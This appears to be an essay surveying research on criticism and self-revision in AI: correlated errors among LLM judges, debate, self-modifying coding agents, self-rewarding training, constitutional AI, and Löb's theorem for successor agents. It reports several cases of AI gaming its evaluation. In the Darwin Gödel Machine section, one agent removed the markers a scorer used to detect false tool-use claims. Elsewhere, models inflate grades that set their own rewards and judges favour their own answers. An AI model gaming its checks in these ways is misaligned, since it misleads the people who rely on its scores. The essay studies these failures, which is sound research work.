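Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made the bolder claim that a group's diversity can matter more than its members' individual ability. In their simulation, solvers search for the highest value among 2,000 positions around a circle, each with a random value. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 11. It checks the position three places ahead, moves there if the value is higher, then tries the other step sizes, and stops when none of them helps. In a group, each solver starts where the previous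 one stopped. Ten solvers chosen at random did better on average than the ten who had done best alone, because the best ones tended to have similar step sizes and got stuck in the same places. As the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains, "diversity" here meant differences in how solvers represent and attack a problem, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age.

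Hong and Page also offered a mathematical proof. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticizes it as a misuse of mathematics. The theorem assumes that wherever the search gets stuck, some solver in the population can improve on that position. It also assumes a population so large that the "best" group consists of copies of one solver. A large random group will therefore always find the best solution and the copies sometimes won't, so the assumptions nearly guarantee the conclusion.

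Another problem is that when the values are random, the solver who does best on one circle has little advantage on the next, so her success is mostly luck. In 2019 Patrick Grim and colleagues made neighbouring values more alike, so that the same solvers tended to do well on new circles. Groups of the best solvers could then beat random groups. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the original models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

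The models of doctors and solvers also leave out disagreement about how to judge results, a difficulty that matters for revising standards. In these models, every doctor agrees on what counts as a cure, and every solver agrees on which of two values is higher.

### Do AI critics make the same mistakes?

Developers often use language models to check other models' work, but even a panel of models from different companies may lack the necessary variety, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong answers would agree 33 percent of the time. For 349 models on another 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers,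 the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

Random choice is too low a baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by measuring how often other models agreed on the same question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more mistakes than expected. They also estimated how many patterns each pair's writings had in common by compressing them together, since texts with more common patterns compress into a smaller file. The pairs with the fewest common patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs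 with the most. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference by itself.

The correlation between AI models' errors varies across studies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although most of the other models it tested erred in nearly the same pattern. A panel of models may therefore be varied enough for one kind of work but not for another.

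A formula from survey statistics estimates how much such correlations reduce the information in a set of votes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, which can never exceed 1/r. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The test had 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent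 of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

Kohli estimates that ten people would have been worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on this and two similar tests. This estimate may be too high because it treats people as interchangeable and so does not account for groups who make the same mistakes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges. Each judge picked the better answer in each of 400 pairs from a standard benchmark.

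| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies but amounted to only 1.4 effective votes. Adding the five small models to the six stronger ones doubled the number of effective votes, yet the majority was still less accurate than the best three judges. On 300 pairs about safety, where the strong judges were much less accurate, all eleven did best, with an accuracy of 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent for the best three. Weaker but different critics seem to help more when the strong ones are not far ahead of them, which fits what Grim and colleagues found about the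 circle.

Similar blind spots also affect how models grade one another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark 39 models' answers to hard exam questions without seeing the official answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 percent from a large Llama model, although the Qwen model scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51 percent. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that mistake as correct, so it can favour similar models without recognising them. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

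Hiding the names of the models does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and that telling the judges who had written each answer hardly changed the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

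### Does debate help?

Majority voting discards correct answers that only a minority gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. One reason to let models argue is that a model with the right answer might be able to explain why the others are wrong instead of being outvoted.

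In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared voting with debate among five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. The copies either voted on their first answers or debated, reading one another's answers and revising their own for several rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1 percent accuracy, voting 76.9 percent and the best form of debate 73.8 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 percent.

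Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy gives every possible answer a weight and adds one to that weight whenever another copy gives that answer. Suppose a copy gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4, and the other copies are also right 60 percent of the time. After it sees five answers, the weights will on average be 9 and 6, so its confidence in the right answer is still 60 percent. Its confidence may rise or fall in a particular debate, but the average stays the same. However, the copies in this model count answers and ignore the arguments for them. If good arguments persuaded them more than bad ones, the average would rise, so the theorem does not show that criticism is useless. Choi and colleagues also improved debate by giving correct answers more influence.

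Other results are slightly better for debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate beat voting among repeated answers by 1.3 percentage points on two reasoning benchmarks when both methods used the same amount of computing.

Models can also disagree in words without reconsidering anything. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models debate 50 questions of opinion. When told to be friendly, the models strongly agreed with each other in 71 to 96 percent of replies, compared with 10 to 19 percent when told to be hostile. Regardless of tone, they kept their initial choice in more than 90 percent of comparisons. These questions had no correct answers, so keeping an opinion need not be a mistake, but it suggests that such groups provide a venue for criticism without much uptake. Qian also describes a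 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in which debate helped a judge answer questions about an article that only the debaters could read. Results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no such advantage. This makes sense if critics help mainly by supplying something the person they advise lacks.

### How much disagreement can criticism survive?

Critics who share too few standards with their audience also fail. Suppose a critic and an author disagree about a fraction d of their standards, the critic notices an error the author missed with probability d, and the author accepts the criticism with probability 1 − d. The criticism then works with probability d(1 − d), which is zero if they agree about everything or nothing and highest in between. These probabilities are invented, so we can't use the formula to find the best amount of disagreement for a real community.

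Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall found a sharper limit in 2018, when they added mistrust to Zollman's model. Their doctors discount a colleague's results according to how far apart their opinions are, and ignore them when that gap, multiplied by a mistrust factor m, reaches 1. If m is 1 or less, everyone has some influence on everyone else. If m is 2, doctors ignore anyone whose estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better differs from their own by 0.5 or more. Doctors who keep testing the new treatment become almost certain that it is better. Any doctor who still puts that probability below 0.5 will then ignore them, and the two camps can disagree forever. A moderate at 0.6 could persuade a sceptic at 0.3, but moderates are testing the treatment too and will soon be too confident for the sceptic to trust.

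*Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports that milder mistrust, where members of a community discount their neighbours' evidence, also makes the community take longer to reach the truth. Pressing people to agree does not solve this. In the simulations of *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), a preference for acting like one's neighbours generally made an accurate consensus harder to reach and could itself produce lasting polarization.

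Disagreement about standards can do more damage than disagreement about treatments, because there may be no result that both sides would accept. This happened to the psychologists at Würzburg and Cornell. Trusted outsiders can sometimes make people ambivalent about a standard, but only if those people will listen to them.

Critics can disagree about most standards as long as they share at least one test whose result each would accept even if it went against them. Different pairs of critics can rely on different tests. Church could refute Ayer's criterion, whatever his own view of metaphysics, because they both accepted logic. If two philosophers share only logic, each can show the other a contradiction, but neither can show that a consistent position is false.

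## What can AI systems now revise in their own reasoning?

An AI system can change an answer without changing how it reasons, just as Peirce's observer could give up a belief about one brass disk and keep the rule that led to it. When a chatbot apologises and offers a different answer, its way of reasoning usually hasn't changed. Its weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training, stay the same while people use it.

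In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) classifies systems into four levels by the deepest thing they change in themselves.

| What changes | What the spam filter might do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Apply the same word list to every message |
| A local rule | Give the word "prize" less weight after a mistake |
| A control rule or learning mechanism | Make smaller adjustments after each mistake, because large ones overshoot |
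| The evaluation criterion | Start treating a lost personal message as worse than an advert that gets through |

An evaluation criterion is whatever decides which changes to a system are kept, such as a set of tests, a model acting as judge, or a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Koch can point to existing AI systems for the first three levels, but he finds "no uncontroversial current example" of the fourth, in which a system revises its own evaluation criterion. Developers often change the criterion they train a model on, but this doesn't count because the model didn't make the change. Koch's conclusion depends on what we count as part of the system. If we include an AI company's staff, the system revises its criteria all the time, but we learn nothing new about what the model can do.

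Koch also argues that any definite decision to keep a change relies on some criterion that stays fixed while the decision is made. That criterion may change later, but the system then needs some criterion for judging the replacement, which brings back the dilemma about replacing standards. Koch does not claim to solve this dilemma. Given his principle, though, it is useful to ask what stayed fixed whenever a system seems to revise its own standards.

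### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system started with one simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, and that agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system then tested the new agent on programming problems and archived it if it could still edit code.

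The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on the Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had gained better editing tools and now made several attempts and chose among them. Progress soon slowed when the researchers kept the agent that made the modifications unchanged. Progress also suffered when they dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, because one bad change then made later improvements harder. The archive gave some protection against lock-in. Twice, an agent in the line that led to the best agent scored worse than its parent but led to better descendants.

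OpenAI's audit later found that some of the SWE-bench Verified problems were faulty, and nothing in this process could have revealed that. Better evidence of improvement comes from tests that were not used to select the agents. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When both agents ran on a newer language model, the original scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent.

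Koch places the system at his third level because it rewrites the code that produces later rewrites, but people choose the tests. They have good reason to keep the tests out of its reach. In a side experiment, the researchers scored agents on how well they avoided falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims.

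The first system also relied on a fixed procedure for suggesting what to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. They point out that getting better at programming helps an agent reprogram itself, but getting better at poetry would not. Their agents therefore contain one part that does the task and another that modifies both parts. Agents that practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots learned to keep records of what worked, which helped them produce better graders of Olympiad mathematics. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes modifications. This is still the third level, because the methods of evaluation stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown that such improvement accelerates.

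Even with fixed tests, it is not obvious which agent to build on. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) observes that the best current agent may not produce the strongest descendants. Suppose one agent solves 50 of 100 problems and its four descendants solve 30 each, while another solves 40 and its four descendants solve 45 each. The first agent scores higher on its own, but when each agent's results are pooled with its descendants', the second group's success rate is 44 percent and the first's is 34. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses this pooled rate to choose which agents to build on.

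### When the judge changes too

Many tasks have no automatic test, so developers use a model as the judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that a self-improving system can then improve only as far as its evaluator allows. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that agents may learn to satisfy the judge's hidden biases. One response is to improve the judge as well.

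*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises how it judges its own agents in stages. During each stage, one judge stays fixed and grades all the agents, while rival judges evolve alongside the agents. At the end of the stage, the system scores the judges on a fixed set of cases with known outcomes, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. A rival replaces the current judge only if it scores higher. When a rival takes over, the system erases every grade that depended on the old judge, so that it never mixes verdicts from two standards.

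Sampling error can still cause a worse judge to replace the old one, but only a slightly worse one. The new judge's measured score must be at least as high as the old judge's. If each measured score is within η of the true score, the new judge can be at most 2η worse, because its score may be up to η too high and the old judge's up to η too low. For example, if the measurements are accurate to within two percentage points, the new judge can be at most four points worse.

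On a set of long programming tasks, adding an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests raised the share of unseen tasks solved from 75.0 to 82.1 percent. The gain is fairly convincing because the tests that decided success did not depend on the reviewer.

The results are weaker where no such tests exist. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of the papers written by the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8 percent for a system whose judge never changed. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system itself, but the gap remains without it (about 44 percent against 26). But no human reviewed any of these papers, and AI judges often make the same mistakes. For mathematical proofs, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, ahead of 4.07 for a system designed by people. The prover lost that lead when the grader that had evolved alongside it was left out,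 with scores of 4.03 and 4.08.

Iacob and colleagues also found that a reviewer evolved under the fixed method accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, they collected the AI-written papers that each outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 percent of both kinds, though it was less accurate on human-written papers than the earlier reviewer. Equal rates suggest fairness only if the papers are equally good, which nobody had checked. The researchers themselves judged the earlier reviewer too generous, and the system revised it accordingly.

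Of these systems, this one is closest to Koch's fourth level because the judge that selects agents changes, although the cases with known outcomes and the rule for replacing judges stay fixed. If the conference had undervalued some kind of good paper, each new judge would be chosen partly for undervaluing it too. In the earlier model of drift, this corresponds to a strong check that pulls towards the wrong value.

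### Can a model find its own mistakes?

These systems run for days or weeks, but people more often hope that a model will notice a mistake while working on a single problem. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. Without outside feedback, the models struggled to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems, for instance, fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one review and 89.0 percent after two. Some earlier successes had depended on telling the model to stop as soon as its answer was right, which requires already knowing the correct answer.

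Developers have since trained models to correct their own answers better. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded a model for its results over two attempts at the same problem. Before this training, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6 percent on the first attempt to 41.4 percent on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0 percent to 64.4 percent between attempts. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model, trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers, had started rechecking its steps without being shown how. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training. It is unclear how much of this gain came from rechecking, and other researchers found that the model DeepSeek started from already rechecked some of its work.

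The finding from 2023 no longer describes the best models, which routinely catch some of their own errors. But they learned to do this from problems with known answers. The external check now happens during training instead of during the conversation, and philosophical questions may have no such check at either stage.

Newer models can also fail to use the ability they have. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on short logical proofs that a program can check line by line. Models often wrote a faulty step in the middle of a proof and then rejected the same step when shown it alone. A person might likewise infer "P" from "if P, then Q" and "Q" in a long argument, though she would recognise the fallacy in a textbook. Even the strongest models had this problem, including some that scored well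 on the individual tasks. This suggests an easy remedy, having the model examine each step separately, though that won't help with a step the model accepts in both settings.

### Should self-criticism have a veto?

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that making an AI agent drop any conclusion it judges unjustified can make the agent worse. He imagines an agent that correctly infers from a program's code that an attacker could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually contain a mistake, but does not identify one. The code is evidence about whether the program can be exploited, while the warning is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether the agent's reasoning was sound. If the part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning but the agent still believes its conclusion,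 it is in a state philosophers call epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one is not justified in believing it.

There is a good argument for making the agent defer. Suppose it receives 1,000 such warnings, of which 900 correctly flag an ill-founded conclusion and 100 wrongly flag a well-founded one. It gains a point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each ill-founded one. Keeping all 1,000 conclusions scores 100 − 900 = −800, while dropping them all scores 0, so an agent that cannot tell the misleading warnings from the accurate ones should defer.

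But perhaps it can tell, in a way its self-assessment cannot. Agolli supposes that an internal signal, something like confidence, is present in 95 percent of the well-founded cases and 5 percent of the others. The signal determines which conclusions the agent keeps, so it keeps 95 good ones and 45 bad ones and scores 50. The self-assessment cannot use this signal, but it has a check of its own, such as a rough test of the disputed inference. His invented figures divide the cases like this:

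| Agent's signal | Assessor's check | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. A veto would change the outcome only in the second row, where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. There the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of 101 cases. Enforcing the veto leaves 38 good conclusions and one bad one, so the score falls from 50 to 37. Most of the 920 correct verdicts concern conclusions the agent would have dropped anyway. A human reviewer's overall accuracy likewise doesn't tell us how often she is right when she disagrees with us.

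The opposite policy, having the self-assessment approve every conclusion the agent keeps, would discard useful information. One of the 39 approved conclusions is bad, compared with 44 of the 101 disputed ones. Suppose the agent has to report its conclusions, scored in the same way, and can first check whether they are well-founded, but loses 0.2 points for each one it checks. Reporting all 140 unchecked scores 50, checking all of them scores 67, and checking only the 101 disputed ones scores 73.8.

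Agolli proposes a principle he calls Comparative Authority. When a self-assessment rejects a conclusion, the agent has reason to investigate it, qualify it or delay acting on it. The agent should have to withdraw the conclusion only if there is evidence that following its self-assessments in this way would improve its record on the conclusions it would otherwise keep. He also warns against training a system simply to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree, because the amount of disagreement doesn't show which of them needs correcting. For example, two agents could each keep 140 conclusions that their self-assessments reject. If 95 of the first agent's conclusions are good but only 45 of the second's are, the first agent needs to correct its self-assessment and the second needs to correct its conclusions.

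Agolli's example depends heavily on how good the signal is. If the signal were present in 10 percent of the ill-founded cases instead of 5, the agent without the veto would keep 90 bad conclusions and score only 5. The veto would raise its score to 36. So Agolli has shown that a veto can do harm, but whether it does in any real system is an empirical question.

Agolli's argument needs a signal that tracks whether a model's reasoning was sound, and he acknowledges that the studies he cites don't establish one. In one study, a classifier reading a model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the model could when asked (0.85 against 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). In another, a model's confidence predicted whether it would give up an answer when challenged. Both studies measured whether answers were correct, and a lucky guess can be correct. No one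 has yet shown that a signal of sound reasoning guides what a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining hidden from its self-assessment. Agolli suggests testing models on true conclusions reached by bad reasoning and false ones reached by good reasoning from misleading information, then altering the signal to see what changes.

### Training on one's own judgments

A model's verdicts on its own work have more lasting effects when developers train it on them. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022) describes an early experiment based on reflective equilibrium. A language model can absorb contradictions from authors who are each consistent. If one author ranks three things A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then most of them rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Small models trained on texts by simulated authors picked up such contradictions.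 The researchers then repeatedly had each model write out what followed from a few of its beliefs and trained it on the results. The models became much more consistent and eventually stabilized.

They did this in a tiny artificial language, and consistent claims can still be false. The same study mentions a real model that placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Reversing any one of these claims removes the contradiction. But Berlin is slightly north of Warsaw, and both are north of Paris, so two of the three claims are false, and reversing only one still leaves at least one false claim.

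Self-rewarding training goes further by letting the model grade its own answers. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a version of Meta's Llama 2 write several answers to each request, mark them out of five, and learn to prefer the ones it had marked highest. Over three rounds, the share of its answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. But its answers also became more than twice as long, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. The model's marks also came to agree slightly more often with human rankings, up from 78.7 to 81.7 percent of the time. This is evidence that the model improved its own grading, since the human rankings did not come from the model.

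Such gains may not last. In 2025, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems by treating the model's most common answer as the correct one. At first this worked about as well as training on the real answers. The researchers found that longer training led to "sudden and complete performance collapse", a phrase Agolli quotes. The models had learned to give the same final answer to every question. A model that always answers "1" is perfectly consistent, so it earns the highest possible reward. Stopping early prevented the collapse, but knowing when to stop requires a few problems with known answers. In a study by David Africa and Hans Ting, which Agolli also cites, models gave the grades that determined their own rewards, and those grades rose without an increase in accuracy.

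A model can also degrade without any grading. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before, and by the ninth a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers do not usually discard the original data. In a simple statistical model where each generation learns only from the one before, every generation adds the same amount of error. The total grows without limit, as it does when a standard drifts. If the new data are added to the old instead of replacing them, the second generation adds a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. So training on generated text need not ruin a model if enough of the original data is kept, although keeping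 it does not remove errors that the original text contained.

People could become part of such a loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, suggests that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users with added confidence, and then learn them again from what those users write. Each side would treat the other's agreement as new evidence. In simulations, groups could become firmly attached to a false belief this way. The researchers also examined real conversations with GPT models and found that the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after some new versions came out, and stayed lower.

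The simulations show that the loop is possible, and the records are consistent with it but don't prove it. A new version may attract different users or suit different tasks, which would also change what people talk about. Variety can also fall because people learn the truth and come to agree, not only because an error is locked in. A stronger test would track particular false claims from a model's answers into its users' writing and then into the next model.

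### Who revises the principles?

Developers also train models on written principles. In "constitutional AI", a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of rules chosen by people, and then learns from the rewritten versions.

Anthropic now gives its models a small part in that decision. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic describes asking Claude models for feedback on the document and hopes that Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium in which it endorses its core values after careful thought. Anthropic says it wants to know if Claude disagrees with something, and that its decisions could change as a result. The models' input is advisory, since Anthropic decides what goes into the text and how to train on it. In Koch's terms, the company revises the criterion and consults the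 model as one of its sources.

The company also acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's opinion of it. It therefore avoids the self-vindication of treating Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. Claude's objections may be more informative, because the training pushes Claude toward agreement. If a model points out that two principles require incompatible actions in some situation, a person can confirm the conflict by working through the case, without relying on the model's values. Deciding which principle should give way is harder, and the model's advice about that comes from the same training that is in question.

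## Can a system have grounds to trust its revised self?

Claude's approval of its own constitution is only weak evidence that the document is right. A proof would be better evidence, since people can check it without trusting whoever produced it. Logicians and computer scientists have therefore asked whether a system could prove, before rewriting itself, that the new version would be better.

### The Gödel machine

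*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that runs two programs side by side, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes, for example by total expected reward. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

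The comparison with further searching keeps the machine from accepting a small improvement when waiting for a bigger one would be better, and from searching for too long. In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine only has to prove that leaving now is better than thinking for longer, even if it hasn't found the best route to the supermarket.

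The machine can replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scores better by the old one. This stops it from adopting a bogus function that promises enormous rewards. The same rule would protect a badly chosen function just as well, because the machine has no other standard to judge it by. The machine may also add to its axioms or replace them with theorems that follow from them, but this will not correct a false axiom about the world. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard objects that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates, since both depend on assumptions about how likely different environments are.

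A false axiom could do worse damage, because Schmidhuber's guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent. If an observation contradicted one of them, the machine could prove anything, including that any rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber replies that stating axioms as probabilities avoids some of this trouble, because a dry day does not contradict a 90 percent chance of rain. Finally, the machine ignores every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, which would probably include most improvements in how to judge a philosophical argument.

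### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

Schmidhuber says that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. This is hard to achieve if the new version will act on proofs that the old one never checked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

Suppose that Ada, an AI system, acts only when she has proved from certain axioms, T, that the action is safe. She wants to build a faster successor, Ben, who will follow the same rule with the same axioms. She can't check each of Ben's actions in advance, because there would be little point in building a successor if she could work out his every move. So she reasons in general terms that Ben will do something only if T proves it safe, and therefore whatever he does will be safe. This requires her to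 prove, for each possible action, that if T proves it safe, then it is safe.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that she generally can't. If T can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", then T can already prove X. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the theorem in symbols, which with T for the axioms are:

If T ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then T ⊢ X.

Here ⊢ means "proves", and Prov(X) is a statement within T that X has a proof from T. The theorem applies to any system with at least the usual axioms of arithmetic. To prove it, we use Gödel's technique to construct a sentence, L, that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". We then reason as follows, using only steps that T itself can carry out:

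1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then X" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L has a proof, T can verify that proof, so "L is provable" is also provable.
3. From these two, X is provable. So if L is provable, X is provable.
4. We assumed that T proves "if X is provable, then X is true". So if L is provable, X is true.
5. But that is just what L amounts to, so we have now proved L. Since L is provable, X is true.

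If Ada could prove the general principle for every action, she could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. If her axioms are sound, she can trust Ben's proof of a particular claim only when T already lets her prove that claim herself. Researchers call this result the Löbian obstacle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this research took place, describes it as a failure to justify "even obviously safe rewrites".

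Ada can still trust a weaker successor. Let T₀ be the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, let T₁ add the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. If Ada uses T₃, she can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. That third successor can't approve another. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand successors, but each would be weaker than the one before.

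The same theorem is a problem for common models of human reasoning. Economists and philosophers often assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this about herself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can consider self-referential sentences like L, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

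### Trusting too little and too much

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid the decline. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver describes both as endless chains of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

A chain of agents can also be too trusting. Suppose Ada's goal is for a button to be pressed once, no matter when. She can build a successor, Ben, who will act only on a proof that someone will press it. She concludes that if she builds him, someone will press the button, so she doesn't need to press it now. Ben and each later agent reason the same way about their own successors, and nobody ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call this the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving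 space-time embedded intelligence*. They show that in their formal model, naive approaches run into either this paradox or the Löbian obstacle, and they offer only partial solutions.

One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions is vulnerable to this paradox. The other, parametric polymorphism, works roughly like a countdown from an unspecified whole number, κ, which might be zero. When Ben proves something about κ, Ada may conclude only that it holds for κ − 1. Suppose Ben acts only if he can prove that there will be no disaster for the next κ steps. Ada concludes that there will be none for κ − 1 steps after he takes over. If the handover is one safe step, that makes κ safe steps, which is what she needed to prove. Ben can then approve his own successor in the same way, without using weaker axioms.

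The countdown also ensures that the button gets pressed. Ada now has to prove that someone will press it within κ steps, and since κ might be zero, she has to press it immediately. But this means she cannot leave the button to Ben even when a short delay would be harmless. She also proves only that her successors will be safe for some unspecified number of steps, not forever.

Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. In a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting some of the code from changes. The machine could then improve how it finds proofs, but it could never correct a mistake in the protected code.

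### A market in logical claims

People usually trust their future selves without proof, because they expect to learn more and reason at least as well. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. A system might therefore trust that its successor is probably right.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about logic, though. Suppose I haven't worked out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Whether or not it is, the answer follows from the definition of π, and the laws of probability require me to be at least as sure of a logical consequence as of what it follows from. So a perfect Bayesian must already be certain whether the digit is a 7.

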